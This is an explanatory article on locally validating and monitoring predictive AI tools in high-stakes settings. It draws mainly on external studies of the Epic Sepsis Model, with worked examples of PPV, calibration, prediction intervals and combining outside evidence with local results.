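# Local validation and lifecycle monitoring of AI systems in high-stakes settings

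## What are local validation and lifecycle monitoring?

Local validation means testing an AI tool on the data and in the working conditions of the organisation that will use it. Lifecycle monitoring means continuing to check the tool for as long as it runs there, with a plan for updating, restricting or switching it off. Organisations need both because a tool that works well with one set of patients, equipment and staff routines can work poorly with another. Most of the research comes from medicine, but banks, courts, employers and operators of automated vehicles face the same problem.

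Suppose a hospital buys an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software calculates a risk score from each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the score is high. The vendor tested it at other hospitals and reports good results. The buyer still does not know whether its laboratory data will reach the software intact, how many of its septic patients the system will miss, or how many false alarms a nurse will get per shift. It also does not know whether patients will get antibiotics any sooner than they would have without the alert. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that many US hospitals run inside their electronic records, has performed quite differently from one hospital to another.

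Official approval does not remove the need for local validation. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, warns hospitals that a system can carry the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European rules, and still perform badly on a particular organisation's patients, equipment or examination protocols. Health Education England's *Local validation*, written for NHS staff, lists similar factors that may differ and adds data pipelines.

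The hospital's unknowns come down to three questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Does the software run correctly?** If lactate results arrive in a different unit from the one the software expects, the score will be wrong however good the model is.
- **Does it predict correctly?** To find out, someone has to compare its output with a reference standard, the best available account of which patients really had sepsis.
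- **Does using it help?** A correct alert that sounds after the doctor has already started treatment changes nothing.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that good performance statistics are essential but cannot establish that anyone should use a model. People often assume that a model is useful because it predicts well.

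### Kinds of validation

Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its development data. This check is modest but necessary, because a model partly fits chance patterns in those data, a problem called overfitting, which can inflate its score. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) built models to predict death after injury from four real predictors and ten variables of pure noise, then tested each model on the same patients they had used to build it. They measured performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models built from small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1, while the model built from all 20,207 patients scored 0.815.

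Developers correct for this by holding back some of the data or, better, by resampling it many times. Collins and colleagues advise against the common practice of randomly splitting the data into training and test sets, because it wastes data and lets developers repeat the split until the result looks good.

External validation tests a model on data from a time or place not used to build it. Temporal validation uses data from the same site in a different period, which *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* rates as a weak test. Geographic validation uses data from other sites. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adds domain validation, which uses data from a very different kind of patient, such as children when the model was built on adults. The test of whether a model generalises is stronger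 when the new patients differ more from the original ones.

Local validation is external validation at one particular site. A tool can pass at forty hospitals without having been tested at the forty-first. Official definitions of external validation differ. For Helsedirektoratet, it is testing by an independent party. Under Health Education England's *evaluation and validation*, the developer can also do it, provided the data come from a different source. A buyer who reads "externally validated" in a sales document should ask who did the testing, where, and in what year.

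Some statisticians would like to drop the word "validated." In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single external study a snapshot of one place and time, and they recommend a local study before a model is used at a specific location. They say that consistently good performance across tens of varied settings would be reassuring but would not guarantee good performance at the next site. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) goes further and proposes recurring local validation in place of external validation.

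### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the vendor tested the sepsis alert at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, compared with 2% at the buyer's hospital. In both places, the alert flags 60% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| Per 1,000 patients | Vendor's test hospital (7% have sepsis) | Buyer's hospital (2% have sepsis) |
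|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, alert | 42 | 12 |
| Sepsis, no alert | 28 | 8 |
| No sepsis, alert | 93 | 98 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 837 | 882 |
| All alerts | 135 | 110 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 31% | 11% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, or PPV. At the test hospital a nurse meets about two false alarms for every correct alert. At the buyer's hospital it is about eight, with the same software and the same sensitivity and specificity. There are simply fewer septic patients to find, and slightly more people on whom the system can raise a false alarm. The general formula is:

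PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the buyer, PPV is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.098), or about 0.11. PPV is the figure that matters to the nurse because it gives the probability that a patient has the condition when the alert sounds. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated for patients whose diagnosis is known, which the nurse doesn't have yet.

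All these counts depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold would catch some of the eight missed patients and add to the 98 false alarms. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about consequences. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient with cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals could reasonably use the same tool with quite different thresholds.

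AUROC doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that, in a random pair of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis has the higher score. The buyer's hospital has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs per 1,000 patients. A serious limitation is that AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

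Such a division would destroy the model's calibration. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about one in ten turns out to have the condition. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an excellent AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues say that calibration also tends to worsen more than ranking when a model ages or moves to a new place, and they complain that claims of validity often rest on AUROC alone.

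To better assess whether a model is useful, statisticians calculate net benefit, which subtracts false positives, weighted by the harm they do, from true positives. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours. Each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive, so the net benefit is (414 − 164/9) ÷ 894, or 0.44. Giving all 894 women the advanced operation would have a net benefit of 0.43. At this threshold, in a group where nearly half the women had cancer, using the model is therefore only slightly better than operating on everyone, a smaller advantage than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. The calculation also assumes that surgeons act on the threshold, which a hospital can check only by observing what they do.

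### How data differ between places and times

The sepsis table changed only one thing, but real sites differ in several ways at once. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is any difference between the data used to develop a tool and the data it now receives. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives dissimilar groups of patients and inconsistent image acquisition as typical causes. Shift that happens over time at one site is usually called drift.

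The mix of people can differ (covariate shift). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the diagnostic logic unchanged. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumour models across 17 centres in seven countries, in which the average age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Variety within a site also matters, because when patients are very similar, their scores bunch together and they are harder to rank.

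Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in how common the outcome is. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines its pure form as a change only in the number of people with the disease, who look the same everywhere. The sepsis table assumes this pure form, but in practice prevalence rarely changes alone. In the ovarian study, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere, and the models also ranked patients better at the cancer centres, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 against 0.85 to 0.93. The buyer's 11% is therefore a first estimate, which the buyer can confirm or correct only with its own counts.

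Measurements can differ too, because of a new scanner, another brand of test kit or a clinician's habits. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, sex, pain and similar traits, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from the circumstances of the X-ray, which may differ at another hospital. More careful measurement can also make a model perform worse if the developers trained it on sloppier data.

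Finally, the same inputs can come to mean something else (concept shift). Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia. Afterwards, the same patches might well have been a sign of COVID-19.

The right remedy depends on which of these changes has happened. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that techniques that compensate well for a change in image acquisition fail when prevalence changes. For changes in prevalence, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) highlights recalibrating the model, the rule that turns scores into decisions, and how developers assess performance.

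### The lifecycle

Published lifecycles divide the work into different stages. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) compares several, from a three-stage US government version to a seven-stage OECD one, and sets out its own version with five. Many of these stages concern building a model. An organisation that buys a model goes through roughly the following sequence.

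1. **Selection.** The hospital decides which decision it wants to improve and questions vendors. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the US hospital accreditor and the Coalition for Health AI, suggests asking how the vendor tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or test the tool on a sample that represents the place of use.
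2. **Local validation.** Staff check the installation, then compare the tool's output with what happened to the hospital's own patients.
3. **Silent trial.** The tool runs on live data while its output stays hidden from the people making decisions. Old records cannot reveal whether live data arrive complete and on time.
4. **Limited use.** One ward or clinic starts acting on the output, which gives the first direct evidence on whether the tool helps.
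5. **Full use.** The hospital extends the tool to everyone it is for.
6. **Monitoring.** Staff keep checking accuracy and outcomes, since care changes over time and the tool may itself change the work around it.
7. **Update.** The vendor releases a new version, or the hospital moves the threshold. Helsedirektoratet wants validation repeated, in full or in part, with every new version from the supplier.
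8. **Retirement.** The hospital removes a tool that performs badly or that it no longer needs.

The middle of this list follows CHAI (2024), and the coalition presented the same order to New York health centres in *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). In practice some steps repeat, because a tool goes back to validation after an update, and the hospital may go back to the vendor if a silent trial goes badly.

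### What makes a setting high-stakes

Few organisations would go through all eight stages with equal care for every piece of software. The effort makes most sense where a wrong output can cause serious, hard-to-reverse harm to people who often cannot check it. *Article 7* of the European Union's AI Act contains a useful version of this test, written to guide the European Commission when it adds new uses to the law's high-risk list. The article takes effect only from December 2027. Its criteria include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether a human can override the output, whether those affected can realistically opt out, and whether they have less power or knowledge than the organisation using the system. Under the article, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

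A missed case of sepsis meets nearly all of these criteria, as does a risk score that helps keep a defendant in jail. A rejected loan applicant may be in much the same position, because they have never seen the score or the data behind it.

Human review lowers the risk only if the reviewer can independently tell when the output is wrong. In CHAI's risk categories, a tool is low-risk on human review if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it, and high-risk if nobody does. A doctor who examines the patient after an alert can check whether the alert was right, but when the tool fails to alert, there is usually no such check because nothing prompts anyone to look. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals decide how often to monitor a tool based on how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. On that basis, the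 sepsis alert needs frequent checks, while software that helps with paperwork needs only occasional ones.

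## How much does the same tool's performance differ between sites?

Hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, and its published AUROC ranges from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.92 at another. These results cover two versions of the model, and some of the variation comes from researchers defining sepsis differently. But large differences remain when one team tests the same version in the same way at several hospitals.

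### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a maker of electronic records software, built version 1 of the model from the data of three health systems. It takes a weighted sum of facts about the patient, such as age, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, and turns it into a score from 0 to 100. The weights were the same at every hospital. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

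The first outside evidence was fairly encouraging. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the early warning score that five Colorado hospitals already used. One author worked for Epic. Across 8,206 hospital stays, the model had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the older score, and 44% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. However, it typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, so staff may already have suspected sepsis when many of the alerts came.

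The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a much worse result from 2021. Researchers there found an AUROC of 0.63 over nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, adds that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

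Two studies at two places can't show whether their results differ because of the hospitals or only because of the methods. A study of nine hospitals in one network is more useful because the same researchers tested the same model at all of them. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the highest was below Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of stays, had the two lowest AUROCs. But one hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70 and another with 6.5% had 0.60, so a hospital could not have predicted its AUROC from its sepsis rate.

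The alert gave almost no useful warning in two public emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) covers 145,885 visits during 2023. Within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the onset of sepsis half the time, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

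*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published AUROCs for version 1 and got 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The pool covers 922,754 patients but only three studies. One study supplies nine of the eleven results, and the other two studies come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping years. The pool also leaves out the Colorado study and another with an AUROC of 0.83, both of which would have raised the average. There is good evidence that version 1 usually did worse than Epic reported, but 0.65 is a rough figure.

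### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022, replacing the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Version 2 also lets a hospital adjust the model's parameters using data from its own past patients, a process called localisation. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters for this, according to Patel and colleagues. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

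*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new version. It covers four US health systems: single academic hospitals in Michigan and Oregon, six Emory Healthcare hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Cleveland, a safety-net hospital (one that treats patients whether or not they can pay). All four localised the model before switching it on. The researchers then collected data from the period immediately afterwards, covering 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis.

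The model scored each adult in the emergency department or on a ward every 15 minutes. The team used the Sepsis-3 definition throughout, which requires new organ dysfunction around the time that staff take a culture and start antibiotics. They discarded any score recorded after a patient met the definition. To compare the sites fairly, they calculated the threshold score each site would need to catch 60% of its septic patients.

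| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
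| Septic patients excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three sites. This time the outside results were similar to Epic's, and at two of the four sites the tool performed better than Epic had reported.

The thresholds are more worrying for a hospital that hopes to copy another's settings. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan has to lower its threshold to 14, while Emory can use 37. Michigan would therefore catch fewer than 60% at Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would get more alerts than they needed for that target at Michigan's. A score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% risk of sepsis, and the table suggests that its meaning also differs between the two sites.

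A higher AUROC didn't always mean a higher PPV. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a PPV of only 20%, while Oregon had a lower AUROC and a PPV of 26%, because sepsis was more prevalent among Oregon's patients. If MetroHealth kept its specificity of 96% but had Oregon's share of septic patients, about half of its alerts would be correct. These figures count each patient once, and the PPV is much lower when researchers count every prediction separately.

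The last row of the table concerns patients who met the definition of sepsis before they had a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, isn't available yet. Some patients met the definition during that time, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. At Michigan they made up 30.1% of all septic patients. For a hospital that wants to know how many of its septic patients will set off a timely alert, these are misses. Counting them that way lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to 42%, and Emory's to 54%.

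While version 2 was sending alerts, version 1 kept running silently on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold, and the AUROC gap between the best and worst sites narrowed from 0.19 to 0.10.

It is unclear how much localisation contributed to this, because Epic changed the algorithm at the same time and none of the four sites tested version 2 without localising it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the unlocalised version at three hospitals around Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each patient once. That is within the range of the four localised sites, but the comparison is loose because the researchers selected scores somewhat differently. Localisation did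 not make performance the same across the four sites, since the differences in the table remained after each site had fitted the model to its own patients.

The study probably overstates the model's performance because the alerts were live. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would make the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small, at least compared with version 1.

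### Epic's other prediction tools

Sepsis might be unusually hard to predict. Patel and colleagues pooled the results of 22 studies, covering every Epic prediction tool that outsiders had tested, and compared them with the company's own figures.

| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
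| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| Death within about a year | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, performed almost exactly as well as Epic claimed. So did a model that predicts death in intensive care, which scored 0.89 against Epic's reported 0.90, though only one study had tested it. The readmission model came close to Epic's figure. Vendor figures are therefore not always inflated, and a hospital that discounted them all by the same amount would underestimate the deterioration index.

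A tool that performs well on average may still perform less well at a particular hospital. Across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the deterioration index's performance ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For every tool in the table, Patel and colleagues found an I² of at least 93%. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain. Chance explains very little in studies this large, so a high I² shows that the differences are real but not how big they are. The lowest and highest results give a better idea of their size, and a prediction interval, which estimates where a new site's result is likely to fall, would be better still.

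Some of the shortfalls also reflect the choice of patients as much as the tools. Two of the three studies of the mortality model included only people with cancer, a more uniform group that is harder to rank by risk. In the third, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older, the model scored 0.82, closer to Epic's 0.89 but still below it. The lowest readmission result, 0.51, came from 467 patients having intravenous antibiotics at home.

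At the same threshold, a score of 45, the mortality model had a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 98% in the older adults, but a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% in patients with metastatic cancer. A clinic that chose this threshold using the results in older adults and applied it to patients with metastatic cancer would get false alarms for 30% of those who survive, instead of 2%.

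Patel and colleagues suspect that publication bias makes the pooled figures too high, since hospitals with disappointing results may never publish them.

### Patients, measurements and time

Van Calster and colleagues trace such differences to patients, measurements and time.

Patient mix can have a large effect. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models of heart disease, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients, it was 0.68. About a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike than the original ones, since many were volunteers in clinical trials with strict entry rules.

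Differences in patient mix probably also explain part of the gap between Wong's four sites. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 in a nine-hospital system in New England and found an AUROC of 0.89. But 68% of the encounters were people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were plainly not septic and easy to rank low. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. At Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROCs of Wong's four sites, the typical encounter lasted about five hours, compared with most of a day at Michigan and more than a day in Oregon. A hospital that wants to use the alert on its wards therefore shouldn't expect an AUROC of 0.92 there.

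Wong and colleagues have a related explanation. Sepsis that begins before a patient arrives seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of Emory's cases and 39% of Michigan's.

Measurements can differ for reasons that are hard to guess from a model's documentation. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which 40 clinicians recorded whether each patient was using hormonal therapy. The share of patients recorded as users ranged from about zero to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because some clinicians asked more carefully and partly because they disagreed about what counted. Laboratory speed creates an equivalent problem for the sepsis model, because a hospital that gets blood counts back within an hour will have usable scores for patients whom a slower hospital can't score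 in time.

Studies of different sites are harder to compare when they come from different years, because medicine changes over time. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the model's average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, but a hospital that tested its calibration in 2001 could have reached a very different conclusion from one that tested it in 2011.

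### What counts as sepsis

Sepsis has no definitive test, so each study has to choose a definition. Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by applying three common definitions to the same scores for 198,494 encounters. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 patients had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the definition the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85.

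That 0.09 spread in AUROC across definitions is nearly as wide as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems in Wong's study. If two hospitals report 0.85 and 0.94 under different definitions, the definitions alone may explain the difference. At any given threshold, a larger share of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 than under the definition with the highest AUROC, partly because more patients met Sepsis-3.

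Differing definitions of sepsis also account for much of the dispute over version 1. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. His team used clinical criteria instead. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong. The more favourable outside results, 0.73 in Colorado and the 0.83 missing from the pooled estimate, fit this account because both relied on diagnosis codes. Differing definitions can't explain the spread within the nine-hospital network, where the definition was the same.

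### Treatment already under way

A sepsis model can also perform well in evaluations by detecting what doctors have already noticed. Version 1 uses medication and laboratory data, so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order itself may raise the patient's risk score.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted, but 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. When scores after the first sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) were also excluded, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, treatment had started before the patient met the criteria.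 An earlier cut-off also gives the model less information, which would hurt any model, so reliance on clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis may not explain the whole fall.

Version 2 seems to depend less on it. In Wong's study, AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they cut off the scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate test. Hospitals differ in how early staff order lactate, which is another reason the same software can perform differently between them.

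Epic responded to the Kamran study by arguing that accuracy isn't the only measure that matters. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests this. It compared patients from before and after the alert was introduced, identifying them by billing codes, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. If the alert also led staff to record milder cases of sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even if no patient had been any better off.

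### Pretrial risk tools in California

Courts face a similar problem. In many California counties, judges consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), predicts whether a released defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. The Judicial Council of California (2024), which makes policy for the state's courts, lists eight counties that use it, including Los Angeles and rural Sierra. The Council's first round of validation studies covered four such tools and included counties with fewer than 10,000 people and one with more than 10 million.

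California's SB 36, passed in 2019, requires every pretrial agency to validate its tool on the most recent data from its own jurisdiction. An agency may use data from a similar Californian jurisdiction only if its own data are unavailable, and it must publish the validation studies.

The law has produced a series of local studies, but their results are hard to compare. The Judicial Council of California's *Sacramento PSA Validation* (2022) uses data from October 2019 onwards, so it includes some months before the pandemic. The Council's *Sonoma PSA Validation* (2023) starts in July 2020 and warns that the pandemic very likely changed the number and kind of people in the programme. The studies also measure different outcomes. Yolo County tested another tool, the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial instrument, on whether the court later revoked a defendant's release, and got an AUROC of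 0.67. In San Francisco, the California Policy Lab's *PSA Validation* (2021) looked at missed court dates and new arrests, so an AUROC of 0.67 there would not mean the same thing as it does in Yolo.

Courts also have a problem that hospitals mostly don't, because a county can only find out whether a defendant would have missed court by releasing them. If judges detain most high-scoring defendants, the ones left to test the tool on are more alike. The tool's AUROC will then tend to be lower than in a county that releases nearly everyone, even if it would have ranked all the defendants equally well in both counties.

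## When can evidence from other settings replace local evidence?

Evidence from other sites can replace a local study if the buyer knows how its patients differ from those already studied and can correct for the difference. It can also do so if the tool would be acceptable even at the low end of the performance range expected at a new site. Otherwise, outside results provide a first estimate to be revised with local data. Outside results cannot show, in any of these cases, whether the software runs correctly at the new site.

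### Predicting the result at the next site

Researchers who review multiple studies usually average the results and report a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely they know the average. A buyer needs to know the likely result at one more site, which can be far from the average even when the average is known precisely. A prediction interval gives a range for that result because it also includes the spread between sites.

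The confidence interval and the prediction interval can be very different. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) pooled 34 reports on sepsis models and got an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. A manager who saw only the confidence interval might expect an AUROC of about 0.89 at worst, but 0.70 would be unremarkable.

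To calculate a prediction interval, statisticians first convert each AUROC to log odds, ln(AUROC ÷ (1 − AUROC)), so that the result can't go above 1. They then use this formula, given in *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026):

Prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true results between settings. The multiplier t depends on the number of studies and is about 2.04 for 34 studies. In the sepsis review, the average is 2.35 in log odds, τ² is 0.665 and SE² is about 0.02. The interval is therefore 2.35 ± 1.69, which converts back to an AUROC range of 0.66 to 0.98.

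Almost all of that width comes from τ². More studies would shrink the 0.02 but not the τ² of 0.665. With an unlimited number of studies and the same spread, the interval would still run from about 0.68 to 0.98.

This range is a reason to be cautious about a general claim such as "AI predicts sepsis with an AUROC of 0.91," but it is less useful to a hospital considering one product. The 34 reports cover different models, so the range reflects differences between models as well as between hospitals. Most were retrospective, and several used the same public datasets, although keeping only one report per shared dataset hardly changed the interval. Results from internal tests can also widen a prediction interval. In *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use*, the pooled AUROC was 0.794, with a prediction interval of 0.512 to 0.934. Removing the three highest results, all from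 models that nobody had tested outside their development setting, narrowed the interval to between 0.585 and 0.889.

### One model in many settings

A buyer needs to know how much the same model's performance varies from place to place. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) estimated this for 469 models of heart and circulatory disease, using 1,603 external validations from a public registry. After allowing for chance, a model's AUROC typically had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between settings. A model that averages 0.70 will therefore usually score between 0.60, which is poor, and 0.80, which is good. Further external studies can't narrow this range, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise.

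The AUROCs from the four health systems that tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model fit this pattern, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. But the registry contains models published up to 2015, mostly older than today's commercial AI tools. For an imaging model, whose performance may depend on the make of scanner, 0.05 is only a reasonable first guess.

The 2024 preprint *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* shows how a single good result can mislead. CRUSADE is a score that predicts major bleeding in patients with a common type of heart attack. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more validations, the average was 0.69, and its confidence interval lay entirely below that of the first validation. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89, or from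 no better than chance to very good.

Half of the 469 models had only one external validation, and a single study can't show how much results vary between sites. In that case the usual software sets τ to zero, which assumes that a model performs the same at every site. van Leeuwen and colleagues checked this by predicting each model's next published result from its earlier ones. Standard methods gave intervals that were much too narrow until a model had about five validations, which only 15% of the models had.

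Their remedy is to borrow the typical spread (τ) from the registry. For CRUSADE's first result, the standard error was about 0.026. Adding a τ of 0.055 gives 0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.026² + 0.055²), or 0.70 to 0.94. This wider interval would have been a much better warning than 0.77 to 0.87, though still too optimistic, because CRUSADE's performance varied more than that of most models. A hospital can do the same calculation with any vendor's figure if the vendor gives a confidence interval.

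The decision depends on the bottom of the range. If a tool's AUROC averages 0.90 across many sites with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new site will rarely get less than 0.80. If the hospital's present method scores 0.65, a local study of AUROC is unlikely to change the hospital's view of which one ranks patients better. The hospital would still need local data to choose a threshold, and there is no comparable figure for how much calibration varies across sites. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that this needs further work and that poor calibration in new settings is common.

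### Combining outside and local results

A hospital that has both kinds of evidence doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose results from other sites suggest an AUROC of 0.80 at a new site, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The hospital then tests the tool on its own patients and gets 0.70, with a standard error of 0.04. The standard way to combine the two is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

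Combined AUROC = (0.80/0.05² + 0.70/0.04²) ÷ (1/0.05² + 1/0.04²) = (320 + 437.5) ÷ (400 + 625) = 0.74

The standard deviation of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ √1,025, or about 0.03, which is smaller than that of either source alone. The relative weight of the two sources depends on how much local data the hospital has.

| Standard error of the local result (0.70) | Weight on the local result | Combined AUROC | Standard deviation |
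|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (very few cases) | 20% | 0.78 | 0.045 |
| 0.04 | 61% | 0.74 | 0.031 |
| 0.02 (many cases) | 86% | 0.71 | 0.019 |

With very few cases, the hospital should mostly believe the other sites. With many, the outside evidence hardly matters any more.

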